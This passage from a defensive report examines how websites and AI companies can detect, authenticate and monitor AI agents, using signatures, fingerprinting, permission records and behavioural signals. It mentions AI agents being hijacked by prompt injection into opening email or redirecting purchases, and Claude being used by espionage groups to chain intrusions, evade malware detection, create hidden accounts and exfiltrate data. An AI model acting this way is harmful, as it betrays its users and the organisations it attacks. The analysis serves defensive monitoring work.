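The cases still help in deciding whether to drop, restrict or keep a rule. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch commands disguised with odd text formatting. It has already narrowed that rule because agents now write commands that look similar. Sophos also restricts by context, treating writes to the startup folder as suspicious unless a trusted installer makes them.

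Sophos would keep other rules unchanged because the activity they catch is risky whoever starts it. That risk can justify blocking an action even if its likelihood ratio is close to 1, since a blocked agent loses a little time while a leaked password can do great damage. But a hit on such a rule shows that somebody broke a policy, and the monitor shouldn't count it as strong evidence of an attacker. Sophos calls its analysis a first pass and says the shift in what its rules catch is not yet large.

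### Recognising an agent and knowing its purpose

Researchers studying agents on the web have mostly tested whether a site can recognise agents at all. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude used a Chrome browser for ten kinds of task, such as filling in forms. One detector, a simple neural network, mistook 39.1 per cent of the agents for humans. Two others mistook 34.5 and 30.0 per cent, and the fourth mistook none.

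The researchers then trained detectors with a third class for agents. In all 30 runs, covering three types of model and ten random splits of the data, the detectors identified every agent and labelled nothing else as one.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that two-class detectors fail because they have no label for agents. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the two-class detectors were trained on no agents and the three-class detectors were trained on hundreds. Choudhary and colleagues concede that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots. It could not then treat agents differently from other bots, which is the real advantage of a third class.

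The clean result also depends on the data. The human sessions came from a public collection of mouse movements by people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and the researchers generated the bot sessions artificially. They removed features tied to the task, such as typing speed, to check that the detectors were not just telling puzzles from web tasks, and the detectors still recognized agents perfectly. But different systems recorded the human and agent sessions, and a detector could have picked up on that difference.

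The signal comes from Playwright, the browser-automation software through which Claude controlled Chrome. A person using a mouse produces a stream of small pointer movements and scroll-wheel events, most of which are missing when Playwright clicks. Choudhary and colleagues still detected every agent after removing all four features designed to capture pauses between bursts of action, though they had expected agents to stand out by pausing to think.

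The researchers removed features one at a time, as in the audit, and could discard 15 of 17 before the detector missed any agents. Discarding the first eight slightly improved its overall accuracy. A detector using a single feature also caught every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent. The detectors also recognised all the agents that the researchers had disguised in various ways, but these agents all worked through Playwright.

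Three other studies compared different kinds of evidence. *FP-Agent* ran seven agents about 1,000 times each on a test site with flight-booking, shopping and forum pages, and had 56 students do the same tasks. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 1,383 visits by six agents, six older automation tools and people. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents and three crawlers 30 times each and recruited 30 people. Each study trained classifiers to identify the kind of visitor, including which agent it was. The table gives the F1 score for *FP-Agent* and accuracy for the other two studies. F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 when both are perfect.

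| Evidence | *FP-Agent* | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | – | 0.596 | – |
| How the encrypted connection opens | – | 0.454 | 0.767 |
| HTTP headers | – | – | 0.820 |
| Timing of requests | – | – | 0.857 |
| Browser details | 0.82 | 0.931 | – |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | 0.999 | – | 1.000 |
| Everything the study measured | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

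Network evidence is weakest for agents that run on the user's own computer, because they share its address and often its browser. The way an agent types and moves identifies it more reliably. Some agents in *FP-Agent* pasted text instead of typing. Those that typed averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keys, while people typed much more slowly and less regularly.

Timing works less well when a site can record only requests. Using request timing, Kang and colleagues' classifier was worse at recognising people than at recognising any other kind of visitor, with an F1 score of 0.54. Near-perfect results also require data from most of a session. After three requests, the same study's combined score was just above 0.6, and a short attack on a login page could be over by then.

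*FP-Agent* also compared its classifier, which caught all seven agents, with Cloudflare's bot detection, which caught one. The comparison favours the classifier because it had trained on those agents on the same site. Kang and colleagues ran a check without the features that could reveal the machine or network instead of the agent. Their combined result stayed perfect, but they did not test later visits or new versions of the agents. Fayolle and colleagues found that settings meant to hide automation often made agents easier to recognise, though they expect agents to get better at hiding it.

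A feature's value can also depend on the software around the model. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which of 14 AI models was operating a browser, using only the model's actions and their timing. The classifier reached F1 scores of up to 96 per cent for individual models, but its performance fell almost to chance when the software connecting the models to the browser was changed. Training on both kinds of software brought the average score back to between 74 and 81 per cent. An audit should therefore count agent products separately where it can, because a ratio measured mostly on one popular product may be wrong for the others.

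None of these studies compared harmful agents with harmless ones. All the agents carried out tasks the researchers set, and *FP-Agent* describes its aim as detection "regardless of intent". On the example service, a perfect agent detector would therefore do no better than the original rule.

Knowing which product a visitor uses, whether from a fingerprint or a signed identity, helps only if attackers prefer certain products. If a product accounted for 30 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of harmless agent sessions, its ratio would be 6, which is useful supporting evidence but far below 104. Fingerprinting is more useful in the audit, where it can separate people from agents so that the builder can count each group.

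Fayolle and colleagues rank features by multiplying the share of a tool's visits that have a given feature value by the share of other tools' visits that lack it. This score works well for identifying tools but would mislead a monitor looking for rare attacks. In the invented audit, trying many usernames would score 0.40 and coming from a data centre 0.28, which makes them look similar even though their likelihood ratios are 400 and 1.2.

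### Skill and range among banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It lists the ATT&CK techniques for which each account used Claude and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

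Among these accounts, an attacker's technical skill and range of techniques were both poor guides to risk, though investigators often judge attackers by them. Technical skill correlated at 0.28 with the other parts of the risk score, and the number of techniques correlated at 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for only 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in risk.

Guru and colleagues attribute this to AI, which lets people with little skill carry out many kinds of attack. The median account used 16 techniques, which they say might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years ago. The espionage campaign of September 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more techniques. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out largely by itself. Using a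 coding agent was not a warning sign either, since 80 per cent of the accounts used Claude Code.

This explanation is plausible, but the study has no comparable scores from before attackers had AI. So although it shows that skill and range are a poor basis for ranking these accounts, it doesn't show whether they ever worked well for ranking attackers.

The best marker of high risk was lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring gives lateral movement a high weight, which may explain part of the gap. Guru and colleagues also expect such techniques to become less distinctive as more attackers use them. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent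 in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise.

All 832 accounts in the study were banned, so its data can be used to compare attackers with each other, but not to tell them from legitimate customers. Lateral movement occurred in 6.5 per cent of the banned accounts. If one in 1,000 harmless accounts also used Claude for it, the likelihood ratio would be 65, but if one in 100 did, it would be 6.5. The true ratio could vary a lot between groups of customers, because companies pay security testers to do this kind of work.

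For the same reason, the weak correlations do not prove that skill and range are useless to a monitor. Banned accounts might all use far more attack techniques than ordinary customers, even if counting techniques barely helps to identify the worst banned accounts. Anthropic could find out by analysing a sample of permitted accounts, including those of security testers, in the same way.

### The most that a set of features can achieve

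If harmful and harmless agents have similar features, no analysis of those features can separate them well. The total variation distance puts a number on this. It is the largest possible difference between the share of harmful sessions and the share of harmless sessions that fall into the same set of feature values:

distance = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A

P(A) is the share of harmful sessions whose features fall in set A, and Q(A) is the share of harmless ones. The distance is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

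A monitor that uses only these features flags some set of values. Its recall is P of that set and its false-positive rate is Q of that set, so the difference between them cannot exceed the largest difference for any set:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ distance

At a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, recall is at most 11 per cent. In the example service's automated sessions, a detector would therefore catch at most 220 of the 2,000 attacks while raising 2,080 false alarms. A better model or a different threshold could not beat this limit.

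Many monitors will fall well short of it. In the invented audit, 70 per cent of attacks and 60 per cent of harmless agents come from a data centre, so this feature has a distance of 0.1. To keep false positives to 1 per cent using this feature alone, a monitor could flag only one in 60 data-centre sessions, chosen at random, and would catch 1.2 per cent of attacks.

The same distance could also arise if a tenth of attacks had an unmistakable feature and the rest looked exactly like harmless sessions. The monitor could then catch that tenth with no false alarms. A small distance therefore rules out high recall at a low false-positive rate, but a few kinds of alert may still be very reliable.

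A builder can use the limit to decide when to stop tuning. A second rule with a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.77 per cent needs a distance of at least 0.79. The two login features together have a distance of 0.58, so no rule that uses only them can meet the target. With real data, the builder can usually only estimate a minimum for the distance. If a classifier reaches 60 per cent recall with 5 per cent false positives on new sessions, the distance is probably at least about 0.55. A classifier's poor performance is only weak evidence that the distance is small, because a better classifier might find a difference that it missed.

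The same limit has appeared in a debate about detecting AI-generated content. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) derives it from Le Cam's lemma, a statistical result that any test's miss rate and false-positive rate add up to at least 1 minus the distance. The paper describes how earlier researchers used the limit to argue that reliable detection becomes impossible as the distance approaches 0.

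A detector can tell two sources apart more reliably when it sees more samples from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if the two sources' distributions are a distance of δ apart for single samples, they are at least 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2) apart for groups of n independent samples. With a δ of 0.1, 600 samples are enough for a distance of 0.9.

An account with 600 sessions could be easy to classify from their combined evidence, even if each session is ambiguous. Combining sessions helps less when they are not independent, since an attacker's script that does the same thing every time adds little new evidence with each run.

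The limit applies only to the features the monitor measures. Suppose a customer and a thief each send the same agent product to buy the same laptop with the customer's saved card. The agents' speed, headers and pages visited may have identical distributions. The distance between the distributions is then 0, and any rule based on those features flags both agents equally often. If the shop also records whether the cardholder approved the purchase, it can tell the two agents apart.

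Adding a feature never reduces the distance between harmful and harmless agents, and some features help only in combination. *FP-Agent* found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut. Each is ordinary alone, but together they are a good sign of an agent. So when an audit finds that harmful and harmless agents barely differ in their surface features, recording something new, such as who approved a purchase or where the goods went, will usually help more than building a more elaborate model of the old ones.

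## Checking who an agent acts for and what it may do

A record that the cardholder approved a purchase is useful to a shop only if the shop can check that the record is genuine. Cryptography lets an agent's operator prove some facts about the agent, while fingerprinting only lets a site guess what software is visiting. As of late 2026, sites can often check which company's platform sent a request, but they have much more difficulty checking which user is behind it and what that user has allowed.

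### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets automated visitors sign their web requests. It relies on pairs of keys, which are long numbers linked by mathematics. The operator makes signatures with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify roughly these steps:

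1. The operator publishes its public key at a web address it controls.
2. Before sending a request, the agent's software chooses which parts of it to sign. These must include the site's domain or the full address of the page, the times when the signature was made and expires, and the address of the public key.
3. The software computes a signature over those parts and adds it to the request in three extra headers. One holds the signature, one lists what it covers, and one gives the key's address.
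4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy.
5. The site checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part, and the site can reject a signature that has expired.

In step 4, the site must confirm that the key comes from the address named in the request. Otherwise, an attacker could sign with their own key, name OpenAI's address, and pass as OpenAI to any site that already had the attacker's key on file.

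A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. If it covers just the domain, anyone who obtains the request can reuse the signature on other pages of the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check for repeated signatures.

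An agent's signature doesn't cover the body of a request, which usually holds the contents of an order or a form, unless the agent also signs a digest of the body (a short code computed from its contents). The protocol makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A shop that relies on signatures at checkout should require it, since the delivery address is probably in the body.

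If an operator's signing key is stolen, the operator can remove it from its published list but cannot alert sites that have stored a copy. If those copies last a day, the thief can keep signing as the operator for up to a day after the key is removed.

### Standards and adoption

HTTP Message Signatures, the general method for signing web requests, has been a published internet standard since February 2024. Web Bot Auth, which adapts it for bots, is still a draft. Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and began accepting it as proof of identity that July. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, more than a year after sites started relying on it.

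According to Lee, Cloudflare classed its first four products as signed agents in August 2025: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote-browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, also signs requests, but it uses one key for the whole service, so a site cannot tell Amazon's customers apart by their signatures. Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Visa and Mastercard have built their agent payment schemes on the same signing method.

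Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some of Google's agents sign their requests, and that those agents don't sign every request. It advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well.

Signing only some requests weakens the defence against forgery. If a site knew that the real agents signed every request, it could immediately reject forgeries like those in DataDome's data. But an unsigned request in the name of Google's agent may well be genuine.

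### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

Operators can publish other details alongside the key, such as a contact address, a purpose and an expected rate of requests. But operators certify these details themselves, as PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* points out. An attacker can register a domain, publish a key and describe the agent as a shopping assistant, and every signature will still be valid.

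A signature also can't show that an agent has been hijacked, because the platform's software signs whatever requests the agent makes, including those that result from a prompt injection.

A signature is mainly useful to a monitor as a reliable way to identify the platform behind an agent. A site can then link limits, complaints and past behaviour to that platform without worrying that someone else is using its name.

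### Many users behind one signature

The label is much more useful for some bots than for others. Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the company's current rules for the automated visitors it vouches for, distinguishes bots that only their operator can direct from "intermediaries", which a wide range of users can direct. A site may trust an intermediary's operator without having reason to trust all its users.

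For example, Lee explains that Cloudflare's remote-browser service does not qualify as a verified bot, because customers decide what it does. A URL scanner built on that service does qualify, because Cloudflare directs it and gives it its own signature.

Suppose that 200 of the example service's 2,000 daily attacks come through one popular agent platform, along with 50,000 harmless sessions. If the service sees only the platform's signature, it can block all 50,200 sessions or none. If it could also see that the attacks came from five of the platform's users, it could block just those five.

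In November 2026 Cloudflare announced a control of this kind, the Hashed User ID. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from an account name but hard to turn back into one. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a site can use the ID to act against one abusive user without shutting out the agent's other users. The site needs only a code that stays the same from visit to visit, not the user's name.

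The control works only as well as the platform's checks on new accounts. If an attacker can open a new account in a minute, each account gets a new code with no record of abuse. Giving a user the same code on every site also creates a privacy risk, because sites could combine their records of that user. A different code for each site would prevent this.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), the position paper behind these controls, argues that users and sites should keep the same relationship and responsibilities when an agent acts between them. Cloudflare sells the tools this would require, and it has not named the members of the coalition that is meant to take the idea to standards bodies. But the argument is sound for fraud. A shop can ban a person who keeps disputing genuine purchases, but the ban doesn't work if that person can return through an agent that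 thousands of good customers also use.

### Recording what a user has allowed

Even if a shop knows which user an agent works for, it may not know whether the user wanted this purchase. To check, it needs a permission record, a statement of what the user has delegated to the agent.

If a customer asks an agent to buy a laptop, a useful record would name the customer and the agent, allow the agent to buy one laptop from a specific shop for up to £900, give the customer's home as the delivery address, and expire on Friday. The customer's bank or the agent platform would sign the record after the customer approved it. At checkout, the shop would check the signature, confirm that the record names the agent presenting it, and compare the order with the limits.

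These limits also reduce the damage that a hijacked agent can do. If a malicious page causes the agent to send the laptop to another address, the order won't match the record and the shop can refuse it. A record that said only "may shop on my behalf" would have allowed that order. But even a narrow record can't stop a hijacked agent from buying an overpriced laptop for £890, because that is within the limits.

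Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation, though it lets several parties sign the same request. Meunier and Major give the example of a user, Alice, whose agent works through another company's remote browser. The agent signs the request, and the browser then adds a signature that covers the agent's. The site can tell that the browser passed on a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it or what Alice wanted.

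*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes extra headers in which an agent would state its identity, whom it represents and what it intends to do. A delegation token would link the agent to the user's existing account, so that it could, for example, read a newspaper the user subscribes to without revealing who the user is. The token is the most useful part for a monitor, because an attacker can easily state a false intention, and signing the statement only proves who made it.

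Permission records also help when an agent oversteps without any attacker involved. A site or the user's company can compare what the agent did with what the record allowed, instead of guessing what the user wanted. This works only if the limits are specific, but people who have to approve long lists of limits will probably stop reading them, as the testers did when approving a coding agent's commands.

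### When only some people may make a request

AI companies have a similar problem with requests for help with hacking. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network and a criminal who wants to rob the bank may ask a model for the same attack code. The AI company can't tell them apart by the wording of their requests, so it needs to know something about the person asking.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, both launched in 2026, vet security professionals and then let them do work that the companies' safeguards would otherwise restrict. Approved users must still follow the companies' usage policies.

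Suppose 1,000 accounts a month ask for attack code, 900 of them belonging to professionals and 100 to attackers. If 700 professionals and five attackers pass the vetting, attackers make up 0.7 per cent of the approved accounts and 32 per cent of the other 295. The company can then treat the two groups differently, even though their requests are identical.

Requiring approval disadvantages the 200 professionals who did not get it. They may be students, independent researchers or people in countries whose documents the company does not accept. Approved accounts also become worth stealing, so they need stronger login protection and continued monitoring.

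Vetting a person doesn't establish that a particular job is legitimate. The tester has the bank's permission to attack the bank, but not its competitors. For the riskiest requests, an AI company could also ask for evidence from the target's owner. A common way to show control of a website is to add a code supplied by the checker to its domain records, which an outsider cannot do.

### Anonymity and accountability

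Requiring agents to prove who they act for and what they may do could reduce people's privacy. Many people read news, look up illnesses or compare prices without telling the site who they are, and they may expect the same when an agent does it for them. Web Bot Auth doesn't address this problem, because Meunier and Major designed it for operators willing to identify themselves publicly. They warn against tying a key to an individual person.

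In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare describes the conflict as a three-way trade-off. It claims that an access-control system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability.

- Decentralised and anonymous: anyone can visit without giving a name, but a blocked visitor can return as somebody new. This is how most of the web works.
- Decentralised and accountable: visitors log in, often through an account with another company, which then learns where they go.
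- Anonymous and accountable: visitors stay nameless but bear the consequences of abuse. Cloudflare thinks this probably requires a body that sets and enforces rules, and knows of no widely used system that achieves it.

This describes existing systems and does not prove that no system could have all three properties. Cloudflare itself hopes to get close to all three with anonymous credentials, which let visitors prove something about themselves without revealing who they are.

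Privacy Pass is the most widely used anonymous token system. After a visitor passes a check, such as solving a puzzle, an issuer gives them tokens. Later, the visitor gives one to a site, which can verify that a trusted issuer signed it. Neither the site nor the issuer can link the token to the occasion when the visitor received it.

One way to achieve this is a blind signature. In simplified form, the visitor's software picks a token number t and a random number r, and sends the issuer t × rᵉ, where e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer signs by raising this to the power of its private key d:

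(t × rᵉ)ᵈ = tᵈ × r

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number, and the keys are chosen so that raising r to the power e and then to the power d gives r again. The software divides by r and gets tᵈ, a valid signature on t. The issuer has never seen t, so it can't recognise the token when somebody uses it.

Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for privacy relays, which hide users' network addresses. It acknowledges several limits:

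- If a visitor with 100 tokens starts to abuse a site after using one or two, nobody can cancel the rest.
- Sites have no way to report back on how well an issuer's tokens predict good behaviour, so new issuers find it hard to earn trust.
- Each token works once, so busy visitors have to keep fetching more.

A token also proves only that somebody passed a check, so an attacker who pays people to solve puzzles gets the same tokens as anyone else. Cloudflare is helping to develop newer credentials that would let a visitor prove a good history with a service. These would be much more useful to a monitor because they depend on what the visitor has done. Even with these credentials, sites could sometimes recognise the visitor from an IP address, a cookie or the timing of visits.

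Cloudflare also warns that anonymous credentials could shut people out. A system that lets users prove they solved a puzzle can just as easily let them prove they have a recent phone from an approved manufacturer, and sites that demanded this would exclude people with older devices. Cloudflare judges work on these credentials by whether anyone can still build their own device and browser and use them to access the web. It says the work should stop if only certain manufacturers' devices can provide the necessary proof.

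Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* that Cloudflare is developing a protocol called PACT with Google, Mozilla and Microsoft to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users. PACT is meant to cover both people and AI agents, according to Collins (2026) in *Keeping the internet authentic*. Involving the main browser makers makes wide adoption more likely, but also gives a few companies a large say in what counts as legitimate.

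Anonymity matters most for reading public pages. A site learns who the customer is at checkout or login anyway, so asking an agent for proof there takes away little privacy.

### What happened with email

Email has been through a similar change. Its original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line, and three systems now make this harder. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending domain signs each message and publishes the key. DMARC lets the owner of the domain in the "From" line tell receivers what to do with messages that fail both checks. Web Bot Auth works much like DKIM, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* makes the same comparison for its signed headers.

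Google (2023) reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75 per cent after Gmail began to require some form of authentication. Spam may not have fallen by as much, because spammers could authenticate too.

In 2004, soon after SPF appeared, the email-security company CipherTrust found that more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF checks. This was partly because there was so much spam, but it also showed that spammers could easily register a domain and publish a correct list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Cloudflare's *2023 Phishing Threats Report* found that 89 per cent of unwanted messages passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC checks.

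The 89 per cent is the share of harmful mail that passed, so calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the share of wanted mail that passed. If that share were 95 per cent, a pass would have a ratio of 0.94 and be almost useless as evidence. A failure would have a ratio of 2.2, which is still weak evidence of harm.

Email authentication became more useful when receivers combined it with sender reputation. Since 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends it about 5,000 or more messages a day to authenticate them and to keep the rate of spam reports below 0.3 per cent. The spam limit depends on authentication, because without it a spammer could ruin an honest company's record by using its name, or escape a bad record by using a different name for every message.

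These figures don't isolate the effect of reputation, because providers improved their other filters at the same time. But they show that most harmful senders can obtain a valid identity, and there is little reason to expect harmful agents to find it harder. Meunier and Major concede that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. A site should therefore trust an unknown domain with a valid signature no more than any other unknown visitor until the domain has built a record of good behaviour.

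### Checking agents after approval

Cloudflare is starting to track bots' reputations as well as their identities. Its verified bots have to identify themselves honestly and behave well, and Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system that keeps checking their behavior after approval. The system measures whether each bot respects robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the pages that bots should not fetch, and whether the bot slows down when a site replies that the bot is sending too many requests.

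Rijo (2026) explains in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* that Cloudflare gives each bot a "trust band", which is separate from risk. Trust builds up over repeated visits, while risk is the chance that a particular request is harmful and can change from moment to moment. Cloudflare plans to let customers choose how low a bot's band may fall before they treat its traffic differently, but has set no date for this.

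In 2025 Cloudflare manually delisted the well-known crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, for trying to read sites that had opted out and then trying to get around the blocks. A graded score might have revealed the problem sooner.

However, the trust bands reflect how well an agent follows crawling rules more than whether it is honest. An agent can obey robots.txt and keep to a modest request rate while it tests stolen passwords. For a platform with many users, the band is also an average, so a handful of attackers among 50,000 harmless sessions would barely change it. Cloudflare's other grounds for removal address misuse more directly. They include traffic that does not match the bot's stated purpose, unpatched vulnerabilities, and an attacker taking over the bot's IP addresses.

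Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare decides who gets this approval. Operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and they lose their listing if their traffic stops. A small developer's benign agent might never qualify. Sites can depend less on Cloudflare by keeping their own records for each signing address, which works for any platform that visits often enough.

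### Agents that do not sign

Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major insist that a site learns nothing from a missing signature about whether the sender is a person or a program, or whether it is hiding anything. That is a sensible rule while few agents sign, but it won't stay strictly true if most harmless agents start signing and most harmful ones don't, because a missing signature would then be evidence that the sender is harmful.

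A missing signature would be weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that on the example service half of the 208,000 harmless agent sessions are signed, as are 10 per cent of the 2,000 attacks. A missing signature would then be 1.8 times as common among attacks as among harmless agent sessions, and 98.3 per cent of the 105,800 unsigned automated sessions would be harmless. Even if 95 per cent of harmless agent sessions were signed, the ratio would be only 18, well short of the 104 that a second rule needs, and 85 per cent of the unsigned sessions would still be harmless.

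Many unsigned sessions would come from small developers or from people who run an agent on their own computer. IETF slides on agents and anti-abuse systems describe agents as "guilty by association" because they are automated. Blocking all unsigned sessions would repeat that mistake by treating a missing signature, rather than automation, as evidence of abuse.

Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish a wrong signature from one they could not check. The table adds a third case, a missing signature, and lists a possible way to handle each.

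| Result | Possible innocent cause | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | – | Apply the limits and record that belong to this signer |
| Wrong signature | An intermediate server changed a signed part, or a clock was wrong | Give no credit for the claimed name, and look for repeated failures |
| Signature the site could not check | The operator's key server was down | Treat as unsigned, and try again later |
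| No signature | The agent's maker has not adopted the protocol | Judge by behaviour and by what the visitor asks to do |

An outage at one operator can make all its agents impossible to check. A site that blocked these agents would lock out all of the operator's customers.

A site can reasonably ask for more proof as the possible harm grows. It can let an unsigned agent read public pages under the same limits as any other unknown visitor. Before that agent changes a delivery address or spends money, the site can require approval from the account's owner, for example through a message to their phone. It should require the same approval for a signed agent that carries no permission record. Google suggests that a site that needs to be fast can respond first and check the signature afterwards, applying any penalty to later requests. That works for search results, but a shop should finish the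 check before it ships an order.

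## Judging what an agent does and what results

An agent with a valid signature can still test stolen passwords on a site that has let it in, so a monitor also has to judge what the agent does. Attackers will try to make their actions look harmless too. A signal remains useful if a harmful agent cannot avoid producing it without giving up the harm. An attacker can change a user-agent string and lose nothing, but one who wants to take over customers' accounts has to log in to them.

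AI has made it easier for attackers to remove signs of malice that the harm does not depend on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. The group could change its tools as often as it liked, but it still had to get into officials' mailboxes and copy their messages, because that was the purpose of the operation.

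A signal that attackers can't give up lasts only if harmless agents have no reason to acquire it. An attacker with 100,000 stolen passwords to test can't give up automation, but automation stopped being a good signal once harmless users adopted it. The attacker's need keeps a signal common in harmful sessions, and the lack of a harmless reason keeps it rare in harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio stays high.

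### What the agent touches

Some files interest almost nobody but attackers. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*, reports on a scanner that posed as 32 AI bots, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, while it searched websites for passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files. A crawler that collects pages has no use for a site's private keys. The scanner could change its name, but it had to request such files to carry out its search. The main harmless source of similar requests is a security scan ordered by the site's owner, who can usually confirm it.

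Most targets are much weaker evidence about a visitor. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Cequence examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October 2026. In 85 per cent of visits, the agent only read pages or compared products, while in about one in seven it went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. HUMAN Security's *CISOs Guide AI and Agentic Traffic* similarly reports that 8.8 per cent of agent traffic goes to account pages, 5 per cent to sign-in pages and 2.3 per cent to checkout.

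Suppose that on the example service every attack has to reach such pages, as do one in seven harmless agent sessions. The likelihood ratio is then 7, and a rule that flagged every session reaching these pages would have a precision of about 6 per cent.

### Going beyond the task

Actions that go beyond the agent's task or permissions should stay useful longest as a sign of hijacking, because a planted instruction helps an attacker only if it makes the agent do something its user did not want. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent opens the user's email, a monitor given the task can detect the mismatch, even though opening email is an ordinary action.

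The monitor needs a description of the task, though. An AI company or an employer may have one on record, but a website usually doesn't unless the agent provides a permission record. People also describe tasks loosely. A coding agent asked to "fix the build" may reasonably install software, change settings and read files that nobody mentioned, and a strict monitor would flag all of this.

Attackers can also state a task broad enough to cover the harm. Other work stays within its stated task but could serve a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins for largely medical purposes, though the same work could also have produced poisons. Anthropic's biological safety classifier let most of the work through, by design. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably detect a user's intent in such fields and that AI companies should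 offer these capabilities only to users they have vetted.

### Failed logins

People who test stolen passwords can't avoid failed logins, because they are testing to find out which passwords still work.

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Pogorelec reports, from Cequence's data, that every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Attackers were testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. They made about 1.5 times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week.

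Cequence advises treating a visitor as abusive, whatever it calls itself, if it only visits the sign-in page and always fails to log in. Failed logins alone would be weaker evidence, since an outage or the site's own block can make every login fail. But agents that work for customers also look at products, and some of them log in successfully.

In a second case, Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a global consumer brand in 31 days. About 82 per cent of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection, so automation detectors may miss much of this kind of activity.

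The data come from Cequence, which sells the method that did well. The 82 per cent is a share of the attacks that Cequence's own analysis caught, so it leaves out any that both methods missed. Without a count of customers whom the analysis wrongly blocked, nobody can calculate its precision either. The case still shows that a low bot score is poor evidence that a login is safe.

Attackers who already have a working password can log in at the first attempt, so they leave no failed logins. Anthropic found that most intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, began with stolen login details, which the attackers tested before using or selling them.

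Attackers can also make fewer attempts per session. Someone with 100,000 passwords to try needs 334 sessions at 300 attempts each, but 50,000 sessions at two attempts each. No session would then reach three failures, but the attacker would have to run a much larger operation.

### Moving data and keeping access

A data thief has to get the data out, so a monitor on a company's network can look for large transfers to destinations nobody there has used before. But harmless agents also upload files to new destinations, and thieves can choose familiar ones. In the hacking cases Anthropic describes, attackers used consumer cloud storage and messaging services, and kept some stolen data inside the victim's own cloud.

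Stolen data may even go to an AI company. MITRE's entry on a September 2025 espionage campaign lists Claude as a route by which data left the victims' systems. A company whose staff use Claude would see traffic to the same destination every day, so the monitor has to check what kind of data moved, how much, and whether the agent's task required it, and some of the data will have left before it can tell.

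An intruder who plans to return also needs access that still works after a password change. In the same campaign, the attackers used Claude to create a hidden user account. The Russian espionage group registered its own devices with its victims' organisations. Administrators add accounts and devices for legitimate reasons too, so a monitor needs to check whether anyone approved the change.

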